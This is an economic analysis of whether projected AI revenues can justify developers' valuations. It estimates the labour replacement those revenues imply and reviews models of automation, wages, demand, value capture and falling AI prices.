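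Other analysts have produced similar totals. Callum Williams of *The Economist* collected several estimates, and *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that they range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in added AI revenue a year by 2030, or five to six times the present level. That multiple implies that AI already brings in about $500 billion a year, far more than the $180 billion for the six hyperscalers, so the estimates probably cover more companies or use a wider definition of AI sales. Their agreement supports the order of magnitude, but less strongly than independent estimates would, because they all depend on much the same spending plans.

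The revenue required has also risen with the spending. In September 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short, according to Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025). Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projected cost of $10.3 trillion for the whole building programme between 2025 and 2032, including chips, buildings and power systems. That averages 3.63% of American output a year, a larger share than the railways or the motorways took when the country was building them.

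Peck reports that Goldman Sachs also found the hyperscalers' AI revenue was still below break-even, but the bank was more optimistic that the investment would eventually pay off. Even Cummings expects AI to produce "trillions of dollars of profits" eventually, but he doubts whether they will come soon enough for the companies now paying for the equipment.

### Why the two requirements cannot be added

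Adding Peterson's $2.79 trillion to the $2.4 trillion or more that the data centres need, to conclude that AI must bring in over $5 trillion a year, would count a lot of money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 of it for computing, the two companies' revenues add up to $150, but the customer has spent only $100.

The two revenue requirements could overlap heavily. In Peterson's reference case, OpenAI and Anthropic keep a quarter of their year-ten revenue as free cash flow and spend the other $2.1 trillion on costs, taxes and investment. Computing would probably be the largest item, and much of the money would go to hyperscalers. But the requirements overlap only partly, because hyperscalers also sell their own AI products and rent computing to thousands of other companies, and the cash that developers keep for their shareholders never reaches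 the hyperscalers. The dates also differ, since most of the data-centre estimates are for 2030 and Peterson's figures are for 2036.

Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). These are four of the six companies that Bernstein and Cummings studied. Even if Anthropic paid all of it within ten years, it would cover only 2 or 3% of what the six need to earn. Most of the revenue the six need has to come from customers who have not yet signed comparable contracts, or from much larger purchases by the AI developers later on.

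Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Hyperscalers supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, and Anthropic buys computing from hyperscalers, so a cloud provider can record revenue that began as its own investment. Bernstein and Cummings say that the future revenue requirement is even higher if such sales are excluded. Spending by final customers is the useful figure for judging how much work AI would have to do, because a dollar of wages can be spent on AI only once, however many companies it then passes through.

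### The bills Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic needs some growth just to meet its contracts. Its November 2 filing listed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Nolan reported. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A confidential draft in September had mentioned at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), though that figure may have covered fewer kinds of contract.

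Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total depends on contractual conditions or comes with a right to terminate, which leaves about $680 billion firm. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

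The company had a reason to sign such long contracts. It told investors that computing bought at short notice costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements, and it blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on these short-notice purchases. Dario Amodei has also said that Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows what demand will be. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. He said it plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the worst tenth of outcomes it considers possible.

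Of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has contracted to pay, $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026. At its third-quarter pace Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year, so without any growth the payments would exceed its revenue. Another $381 billion or so is due from October 2027 to the end of 2030, about $117 billion a year.

Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. To maintain that ratio, it would need around $235 billion a year, about three and a half times its recent pace. That is a demanding target, but a $2 trillion valuation would require much more revenue, between 12 and 46 times the recent pace by year ten, depending on which of Peterson's cases is right. Anthropic could therefore pay every supplier in full and still earn far too little to justify that valuation to its shareholders.

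Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than it has. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. The company acknowledges this mismatch in its prospectus, writing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

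Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover its contracts for over a year and a half without any sales. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed, so it has not been funding its operations mainly with investors' money. The commitments make rapid growth necessary, but they do not determine its source.

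### Turning revenue into work

Suppose AI does work for which employers would otherwise have paid a number of people a certain wage. The work is worth the number of people multiplied by the wage, and the developer receives its capture share of that. Turning this round gives the amount of work behind any level of revenue:

jobs' worth of work = revenue ÷ (capture share × yearly pay)

To earn $2.5 trillion a year, a little below Peterson's reference figure, developers would need to do the work of 25 million jobs paying $100,000 a year if they kept the entire value of that work and left employers no saving. If they kept a tenth, they would need to do the work of 250 million such jobs, well above the roughly 160 million people now employed in the United States. Competition and bargaining determine where the developers' share falls between a tenth and the whole.

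The table applies the same calculation to Peterson's results, again at $100,000 a job. The higher prices are $2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.43 trillion for OpenAI.

| Combined yearly revenue | Developers keep everything | Developers keep a fifth | Developers keep a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $733 billion (spring prices, optimistic) | 7 million jobs | 37 million | 73 million |
| $1.41 trillion (higher prices, optimistic) | 14 million | 71 million | 141 million |
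| $2.79 trillion (spring prices, reference) | 28 million | 140 million | 279 million |
| $5.37 trillion (higher prices, reference) | 54 million | 269 million | 537 million |

The result depends as much on the wage as on the capture share, and $100,000 is a high wage. It is close to the average cost of an American employee, since $15 trillion in wages and benefits divided among 160 million people is about $94,000. Worldwide, $58 trillion in labour income divided among some 3.6 billion workers is only about $16,000 each. If developers kept a tenth of that wage for each job replaced, $2.5 trillion in revenue would require almost 1.6 billion jobs' worth of work, or more than 40% of all paid work. In practice, developers would look for customers in rich countries first, where each job replaced is worth more.

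Pay will also rise before year ten, and Peterson's revenue figures are in that year's dollars. If wages grow by 3% a year, a $100,000 job will pay about $134,000 by then, and the 250 million falls to about 186 million. A job's worth of work could also consist of one hour a week from each of 40 people who all keep their jobs.

### The same revenue without replacing anyone

The same revenue looks affordable when spread over enough people. If there are a billion knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information), $2.79 trillion a year is $2,790 for each of them, or about $233 a month. The optimistic figure of $733 billion is $733 a year each, or $61 a month. The billion is an assumption and equals a little over a quarter of the world's workers. If there were half as many knowledge workers, the amounts per person would double.

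Employers already pay more than $61 a month for some workers' software. But $61 a month is about three times the price of the business seat that Peterson uses as a benchmark, which is $240 a year, and $2,790 a year is almost twelve times that price. If all of the billion workers had a $240 seat, developers would collect $240 billion a year, about a third of the optimistic requirement.

So most of the revenue would have to come from metered use. Peterson makes the same point for OpenAI alone. Two hundred million consumer subscriptions and a hundred million business seats, many times what OpenAI had in February, would bring in $52.8 billion a year. OpenAI would still need $295 billion from metered use in the optimistic case, or $1.27 trillion in the reference case. Metered use can grow whether or not customers keep their staff.

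Comparing $2,790 a worker with 250 million jobs doesn't show that replacement is unnecessary, because only the second figure is based on developers keeping a tenth of the value they create. An employer that pays $2,790 for a tool also expects to keep most of the benefit. If the developer's share is again a tenth, the tool has to add $27,900 a year to what each worker produces.

A tool might be able to add $27,900 to the output of a well-paid American lawyer, but the average knowledge worker earns far less. If a billion knowledge workers receive half of the world's labour income, they earn $29,000 each on average, and adding $27,900 would nearly double their output. In the optimistic case, the tool would need to add $7,330, or about a quarter, which is easier to imagine over ten years.

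The total value AI has to create is the revenue divided by the share developers capture, so it is the same in both versions. If developers need $2.79 trillion a year and capture a tenth of the value, AI has to create $27.9 trillion a year, almost half of the world's present labour income. No single occupation could supply that much, so developers would have to sell to most of the economy. If they needed only $733 billion and captured half the value, the total would be about $1.5 trillion, and a few well-paid occupations such as programming, law and finance might be enough. Income from advertising or new drugs would reduce the amount that has to come from work.

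Whether AI can create that value without replacing people depends on how much more customers want to buy, which none of these calculations includes. Suppose AI makes a billion workers 10% more productive. If customers buy all the extra reports, software and legal advice, everyone can stay in work and the higher sales pay for the AI. If customers want no more than before, employers need only about 909 million of those workers, and the money for the AI has to come from the wages of the other 91 million.

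## Economic models of AI as a substitute for labour

Dividing a revenue target by wages shows how much work AI would have to do, but it treats wages, prices and demand as fixed. If AI did the work of a hundred million people, all three would change. Economists use models to work out what AI's owners would earn, whether pay would fall, and who would buy what the machines produced. Most of these models treat AI as capital, meaning the equipment, buildings and software that businesses own. They don't distinguish a developer such as Anthropic from the owner of a data centre, so they can help show whether replacing labour could make AI's owners rich as a group, but not which of them would benefit.

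### Dividing production into tasks

Many of the models build on work that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2018. In their framework, output comes from a large number of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and a firm gives each task to whichever costs less per unit of work. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time, while software costs $50 an hour and checks a hundred. The clerk costs $3 an invoice and the software 50 cents, so the firm automates the task even though the software costs more per hour.

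When a firm uses AI to automate a task, workers lose that task, which economists call the displacement effect. But the firm can charge less, sell more and hire people for tasks that machines can't do, which is the productivity effect. Businesses may also create new tasks for people. Whether pay rises or falls depends on which effects are larger, and economists can't determine that from theory alone.

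Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, use a model in which each task takes a fixed share of total spending, whatever it costs. Labour's share of income then equals the share of tasks that people still do. If AI reduces that share from 60% to 50%, workers' total pay rises only if output grows by more than a fifth.

### When a larger stock of AI lowers the labour share

Firms can also buy more AI for the tasks it already does. The effect on the labour share then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. At an elasticity of 2, for example, they raise the ratio by 2%.

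Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use the standard formula for output:

Y = A[aKᵖ + (1 − a)Lᵖ]^(1/p), where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is general productivity and a is the weight of capital in production. If competition makes employers pay workers what their last hour adds to output, then

labour share = (1 − a) / (akᵖ + 1 − a)

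where k is capital per hour of labour. When the elasticity is above one, p is positive, so kᵖ grows as firms add capital and the labour share falls. When the elasticity is below one, p is negative, kᵖ shrinks and the labour share rises. Machines have become plentiful but still need people to work with them, so the scarce workers collect more of the income. At exactly one, the share stays where it was.

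The table shows the formula's results if capital per worker rises tenfold, starting from k = 1 and a 60% labour share of income.

| Elasticity | Labour share afterwards | Rise in output per worker | Rise in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 56% | 144% |
| 1 | 60% | 151% | 151% |
| 2 | 32% | 248% | 86% |

Owners gain most in the last row, which is roughly the outcome investors in labour substitution hope for. Wages still rise in that row, because extra capital makes each hour of work more productive. Wages are at greater risk when AI takes over new tasks, which raises a in this formula. The labour share can then fall even at an elasticity of one, as it does in Fornaro and Wolf's version.

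Most published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries, so on past evidence a growing capital stock would not have lowered the labour share. But their data end between 2019 and 2021 and cover every kind of capital, including lorries and office buildings, which are much weaker substitutes for an analyst than an AI model that can do the analyst's whole job.

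Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate kind of capital with its own elasticity of substitution. In that model, better AI raises wages unless the elasticity between labour and AI exceeds a threshold, which Wabenga Yango places well above standard estimates. This result is reassuring only if estimates based on existing technology also apply to AI designed to work without people.

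### A smaller share of a larger income

The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If a worker produces $100 an hour and labour receives 60%, the wage is $60. If automation cuts the share to 55% but raises output to $115, the wage rises to $63.25.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and the independent researcher B.N. Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share of income that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers the share raises the average wage.

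Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is too high in this sense in all twelve countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the share, say from 60% to 59.4%, goes with a rise of about 2.4% in average wages. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

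The estimates are less solid than the theorem. At an elasticity of one, Autor and Kausik's formula for the effect of a 1% *rise* in the labour share on wages reduces to 1 − (labour share × ln k), and ln k depends on the units of capital. With a labour share of 60% and $250 of capital per hour worked, the result is −2.3, so a falling share raises wages. Measuring the same capital as 0.25 thousand dollars gives +1.8, so a falling share lowers them. The choice of units can't affect actual wages, but the results differ because the calculation holds A constant while the labour share changes, which is a different assumption in each unit. The figure of 2.4% therefore depends partly on a choice that the data don't determine.

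The theorem also requires competition. Autor and Kausik warn that if the labour share falls because companies use market power, wages fall directly, with no offsetting gain in output. Their result is therefore hard to combine with today's valuations, because an AI developer that earned unusually high margins for decades would probably have considerable market power. Even under competition, the average wage could rise while pay fell in the occupations that AI entered.

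### The case for automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a theoretical case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will create most of its value by automating labour across the economy. The heads of AI companies tend to stress scientific discovery instead. If they are right, developers might earn a great deal from new drugs and materials while most people keep their jobs. Erdil and Barnett think research is too small a part of the economy for that to happen.

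Erdil and Barnett's main evidence comes from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and development. Erdil and Barnett add roughly the same amount for public research and for benefits that spread beyond the company that paid for the research. In total, research and development accounts for about a fifth of the growth, while additional capital accounts for around half.

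They then compare how more labour and more research would each affect output. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research caused all the growth that capital and labour don't explain, which they consider an unsupported assumption, its effect would be only about half that of labour. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research staff. When a company makes a discovery, its competitors and customers usually get most of the benefit.

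Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will have taken over many ordinary jobs by the time it can do a scientist's whole job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's work, and only one of those six was among the five most important. The other eight needed laboratory skills, coordination with other people or long stretches of independent work. These were their own guesses in early 2025. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks on a computer, but handling tissue samples still requires a person or a robot.

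A possible exception is research on AI itself. If AI could improve its own software, each improvement could help produce the next, and progress might accelerate without any change in the rest of the economy. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the usual version of this idea as an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". Erdil and Barnett doubt it, because AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as researchers with ideas. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, a shortage of chips would soon limit what even a million automated researchers could do. They concede that nobody has a good estimate of how far one can replace the other, and use a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing as a guide.

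The growth accounting supports a broad market better than it supports replacement. A tool that makes every worker 10% more productive adds about as much effective labour as expanding the workforce by 10% with AI workers, and the 0.6 figure applies equally to both. Erdil and Barnett therefore give developers a good reason to sell to accountants and call centres as well as laboratories, but tools that assist workers could supply much of the same value. Their figures also measure gains to the economy rather than developers' revenue. Erdil and Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, the startup that put its potential market at $60 trillion a year in wages.

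### An estimate of small gains

Acemoglu reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), though his figures date from an earlier period of the technology. He calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, down from 0.71% in an earlier draft.

Acemoglu started from earlier research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within a decade. In experiments on writing and customer service, AI had saved an average of 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half of all costs. Multiplying these four numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.5%, because much of the remaining work is harder for AI to learn than the tasks in the experiments.

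Today's valuations would make little sense if he were right. A gain of 0.66% would be worth about $800 billion a year if it were applied, generously, to the whole world's output of $120 trillion. The experiments measured savings before subtracting the price of the AI, so customers and developers would have to split that sum. In Peterson's optimistic case, OpenAI and Anthropic alone need $733 billion in year ten. The gain would be worth more by then because the world economy will be larger, but the two companies would still have to keep most of it.

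In 2024, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to productivity growth each year. Their median was 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The range is so wide because the formula multiplies inputs that are all uncertain. Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision, and his 27% from experiments with early chatbots. If firms could profitably use AI for all of the affected work and it saved half the labour, the same formula would give more than 5%.

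Other critics objected that the formula counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. Acemoglu had excluded discoveries because he did not expect them to have much effect within ten years.

Fornaro and Wolf cite a 2026 paper by Acemoglu and several colleagues as early evidence that firms are using AI to expand the range of tasks that capital performs. This doesn't necessarily contradict Acemoglu's low estimate. He and Restrepo had already described "so-so" automation, which is just cheap enough to displace a worker but saves the employer very little. Widespread so-so automation could put many people out of work while creating little extra income for AI developers to collect.

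### Real technology at unsustainable prices

In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), Ricardo Caballero of MIT describes how AI share prices could be too high, later fall, and still leave the economy permanently richer. His model depends on AI's ability to replace labour.

The return on capital normally falls as businesses accumulate more of it, because each worker can use only so many machines. If capital receives a third of income and the workforce stays the same, doubling the capital stock cuts the return on each unit by 37%. In Caballero's model, AI capital acts as additional workers, so owners can expand the machines and the workforce together, and the return stays flat while AI takes over tasks. Each unit of capital then earns its owner exactly the wages of the labour it could replace. The return starts to fall again only when AI reaches a limit, such as a shortage of electricity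 or of firms able to reorganise around it.

The growing profits go to owners, who save more of their income as they become richer. With so much saving available, they accept a lower rate of return, which makes a large stock of capital worth maintaining. The economy can therefore settle in either of two stable states, one with little AI and one with a lot. The build-up can sustain itself once it passes a threshold between the two, but investors who price capital correctly will never finance enough to reach that threshold from below.

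In Caballero's model, excessive optimism can move the economy to a higher level of capital. When investors believe that AI will earn an extra return, the price of capital rises, and businesses build more because they can sell what they build for more than it costs. The extra return never arrives, so the belief fades. Caballero models the expected extra return after t years as x₀/(1 + h₀t), where x₀ is the initial expectation and h₀ is how quickly investors learn. If h₀ is 0.5 a year, the expected extra return halves in two years and falls to a quarter of its initial value after six.

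The outcome depends on whether the economy crosses the threshold before investors lose confidence. If it does, prices fall to a level that the larger economy can support, and the capital stock remains. Otherwise, prices fall much further, investment stops, and the capital stock shrinks to its original level. Investors who bought during the boom earn less than they expected even if the technology succeeds.

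In one model of AI as a substitute for labour, further investment never lowers wages. Wages rise before AI deployment starts, stay flat during deployment, and rise again after it reaches its limit. Suppose an economy with 100 workers doubles its stock of ordinary machines and adds AI that does the work of another 100 workers. Output doubles and each worker earns the same as before, but the workers' share of income halves.

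That result depends on Caballero's assumption that the quantity of AI capital grows while the amount of work each unit can do stays constant. If each unit could do twice as much, his formula would put the flat wage about 21% lower when capital's weight in production is a third. Leaving out such gains is a serious omission for a technology whose cost keeps falling.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models what happens as AI becomes more productive. It finds that total output rises but the pay of workers AI can replace falls, because they compete with AI and its price limits what they can charge. In the same model, the pay of people needed to build AI grows faster than the economy.

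Caballero describes the numbers behind his figures as illustrative. His model shows that an overpriced boom can leave useful capital behind, but not how close the current boom is to the threshold. The capital must also last long enough to matter. AI chips are short-lived, so their owners would have to keep replacing them after share prices fell.

### Who would buy the output

A common objection to the bet on replacing labour is that machines don't replace workers' spending. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so the businesses that replaced them lose sales and have less money to spend on AI. Employers can presumably foresee this, which raises the question of why they would keep replacing workers.

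*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that each employer keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but suffers only a small part of the lost sales. With the paper's illustrative numbers, an employer that uses AI to do a $100 task for $30 saves $70. The displaced worker replaces $30 of the lost $100 wage from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the employer loses $5 of those sales and its competitors lose $30.

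Each further task is harder to automate than the last, so the firms stop at some point. With these numbers, seven firms acting separately automate 65% of their tasks. If they could agree to maximise their combined profit, they would stop at 35%. For every $100 of original wages, automation adds $6.13 to profit at 35% but only $1.63 at 65%, so competition loses the firms almost three quarters of the gain.

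Expensive AI makes the outcome worse. Suppose AI costs $80 a task, $20 less than a worker, and all tasks are equally easy to automate. Automating a task saves an employer $20 and reduces its own sales by only $5, so every employer automates every task. Across all employers, each automated task reduces sales by $35 and saves only $20.

The trap harms employers and workers, but AI developers may benefit from it, at least at first. In the seven-firm example, customers buy AI for nearly twice as many tasks as would serve their joint interest. The objection is a weak reason to expect low AI sales in the next few years. It matters more for the long-run revenue that today's valuations depend on, because customers can provide that revenue only if they stay in business.

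Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. When they relax this assumption, firms automate less, but still too much. If owners in the $30 example spend half of their profits on those products, the seven firms automate about 61% of their tasks instead of 65%, while 35% would be best for them jointly. The excess would disappear only if owners spent all of their profits on the industry's products. In the $80 example, even spending all of the savings would not replace the lost sales, because each automated task saves $20 and costs the industry $35 in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think owners' spending would reduce the problem in practice but not eliminate it.

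A model of one industry makes it hard to judge how much spending the whole economy would lose. If an owner buys a yacht instead of restaurant meals, restaurants lose sales but boatyards gain them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that the effects of layoffs also spread between industries, since boatbuilders who lose their jobs spend less at restaurants. Whether total demand falls depends on what owners do with all their extra income, including the part they invest.

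Fornaro and Wolf model the whole economy and find that AI's effect on output and unemployment depends on the central bank. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners save much of their income. If AI shifts income to owners and economic policy doesn't respond, consumption falls. Businesses then expect weak sales and cut investment, so output drops and unemployment rises even though technology has improved.

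If the central bank sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom. Investment rises first, as firms build the equipment they need to automate. Workers' consumption eventually grows too, because the increase in output outweighs their smaller share of it.

The central bank may find it difficult to maintain full employment. Employers want less labour at first, so full employment requires lower real wages. Workers resist cuts to their money wages, so prices have to rise faster instead. Later, weak consumption could push the necessary interest rate below zero, which central banks can't easily achieve. Fornaro and Wolf suggest supplementing monetary policy with employment subsidies or cuts to labour taxes, and they stress that they are not predicting a slump.

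Investment in AI is already a source of demand. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, identifies two things people could mean when they say AI is keeping the US economy out of recession. One is that rising share prices make shareholders feel richer, so they spend more. The other is that building data centres creates work and orders for equipment. Both effects depend on investors' expectations of future profit. They can support demand during the build-up, but if that profit is meant to come from replacing labour, it is still unclear who will buy the output afterwards.

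Governments can also move spending power back to people who have lost work. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) increases sales without reducing the incentive to automate. Insurance that replaces displaced workers' lost wages reduces the damage directly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the employer's competitors lose as a result. In the seven-firm example, the tax would be $30, which would double the cost of using AI and reduce automation to 35%, so developers would have a strong interest in opposing it.

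Jackson and Kanik find that transfers could leave every group of workers better off, because AI increases total output. If the transfers only maintain the consumption of workers whom AI can replace, the tax on the better-paid workers who build AI first rises and later falls, as economic growth makes the payments easier to afford. If the transfers share the gains equally, the tax has to keep rising. They also find that a monopoly seller of AI would charge more and slow its adoption. Whether voters and governments would choose to make these transfers is a political question.

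### How far data constrain the models

Some of the disagreement about lost demand comes from the models' assumptions. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that investment absorbs all saving, so a shortage of buyers can't occur however many people AI replaces. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model starts from the opposite position, with owners spending nothing in the industry. Neither result is evidence of how much demand a real economy would lose.

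Existing evidence makes the demand problem plausible. Studies of past layoffs have found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings, and research on household spending shows that the rich save a larger share of their income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a test for the trap. Cheaper production should normally raise profits, so a fall in profits across an industry during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for such a test.

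In Bayraktar (2026), *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, AI's effect on household consumption can depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. In the pessimistic scenario, AI displaces many low-skilled workers, makes it harder for them to move into skilled work and makes existing equipment obsolete, and its profits go to a small group of owners. Households end up consuming less than they would without automation. In the optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity more, its ownership is broader, and consumption rises.

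Bayraktar drew on data for the wage gap between skill groups, jobs' exposure to AI and share ownership, but had to assume how AI affects retraining and how quickly it makes other equipment obsolete. Reversing only the retraining assumption, so that AI helps people move into skilled work, substantially raises consumption and output for the same amount of automation. A rough check against recent American data on AI adoption, investment, pay, share ownership and spending places the economy near the boundary between the two scenarios.

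## How much of the saving a developer can keep

If a worker does a task for $50 and an AI model can do it equally well with $1 of computing, replacing the worker saves $49. Who gets the $49 depends on competition. A developer with the only such model can charge almost the full wage, say $49. The employer is then $1 better off, and the developer keeps $48 after paying for the computing. If a second developer offers an equally good model for $40, the first has to match that price or lose the sale, and each can profitably undercut the other until the price is close to $1.

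The employer then saves nearly $49, but probably won't keep it for long either. Its own competitors can buy the same AI and cut their prices, so most of the saving passes to consumers. The worker loses the task in both cases, while the developer's revenue differs by a factor of almost 50.

Even a sole seller may not capture the full value if it has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose a task is worth $50 to each of 100 customers and $10 to each of another 700. A price just under $50 brings in about $5,000 from the first group, while a price just under $10 brings in about $8,000 from both groups and still earns more after computing costs. The work is worth $12,000 to all the customers together, so the developer's capture share is about two thirds.

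Most markets lie somewhere between a sole seller and identical rivals. The $50 wage sets an upper limit on the price, but competition can push it lower. If the rival model costs $1 a task but makes mistakes that cost the employer $6 a task to correct, a developer whose model makes no mistakes can charge up to $7. If the rival's next version makes half as many mistakes, the developer can charge only up to $4. The developer's income therefore depends on how far its model is ahead of the next-best one, and for how long.

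### What innovators have kept in the past

Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War. Surplus here means the value of an innovation minus the cost of producing the goods. The innovators' share counts only profits above the normal return on investment and risk, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

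The 2.2% covers the whole life of an innovation. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the surplus in the first year and that these extra profits then shrink by 20% a year, as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the product. After five years innovators keep about 2.3%, while customers still get the full benefit. A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and also concluded that innovators capture a tiny fraction of the surplus.

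In Peterson's reference case, OpenAI and Anthropic together produce about $697 billion of free cash flow in year ten. If that were 2.2% of the surplus from their models, the surplus would be about $32 trillion a year, more than half of the world's current labour income.

That figure is probably too high, because free cash flow includes the normal return that Nordhaus left out. The lifetime average may also be wrong for companies that release new models every few months. If most of their income came from models less than a year old, the 7% rate would be more suitable, and the surplus would be about $10 trillion.

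Nordhaus compared profit with surplus, whereas the capture share compares revenue with the whole value of the work, so neither percentage is a capture share. Adding the two companies' spending of about $2.1 trillion to a surplus of $32 trillion gives about $34 trillion of value, and their revenue of $2.79 trillion is 8% of that. If the surplus is $10 trillion, their revenue is 23% of the value. Nordhaus's estimates therefore correspond to a capture share of roughly 8% to 23% in the reference case, well above the 2.2% that people are likely to quote.

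An average for the whole economy may still be a poor guide to AI. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and users get nearly all the benefit, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let producers keep much more of it. Nordhaus thought computing and internet companies probably kept a smaller share than average, because competitors entered easily and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy.

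Nordhaus also applied this to the share prices of the late 1990s. If those companies could have kept 90% of the surplus from a surge in productivity, their value would have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they had kept only the average share for the post-war economy, it would have risen by $400 billion. He suggested that investors might have been right about the technology but overestimated how much of its value the companies could keep.

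### How quickly prices are falling

AI prices have fallen much faster than those of most earlier technologies. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a PhD-level science test at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

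A fall like that would cut the computing cost of the $50 task from $1 to about 8 cents in a year. With several equally good sellers, the price would fall too, and each seller would need to do 13 times as many tasks to earn the same revenue. The capture share on each task would drop from 2% to about 0.15%, even if the developers' profit margins stayed the same.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. They suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. The developer of the better model in the example could charge $7 for the same reason.

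The 13-fold figure is imprecise. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier measurements ranging from a threefold yearly fall on one mathematics contest to a thousandfold fall for some levels of performance. The cost of finished work also includes failed attempts and human checking, which are unlikely to become cheaper as quickly.

Customers also appear to spend part of the saving on better models. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from customers' applications to models from many developers. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Vercel, 2026) reports that the gateway's average price per token rose by almost 20% in May, stayed steady in June and fell by 13.6% in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2% in August. Together, these changes left the price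 about 20% lower than in April. At Epoch's rate, the cost of a fixed level of performance would have fallen by about 57% over the same four months. The comparison is only suggestive, because Vercel's figures measure the price of a token and Epoch's measure the cost of reaching a given test score.

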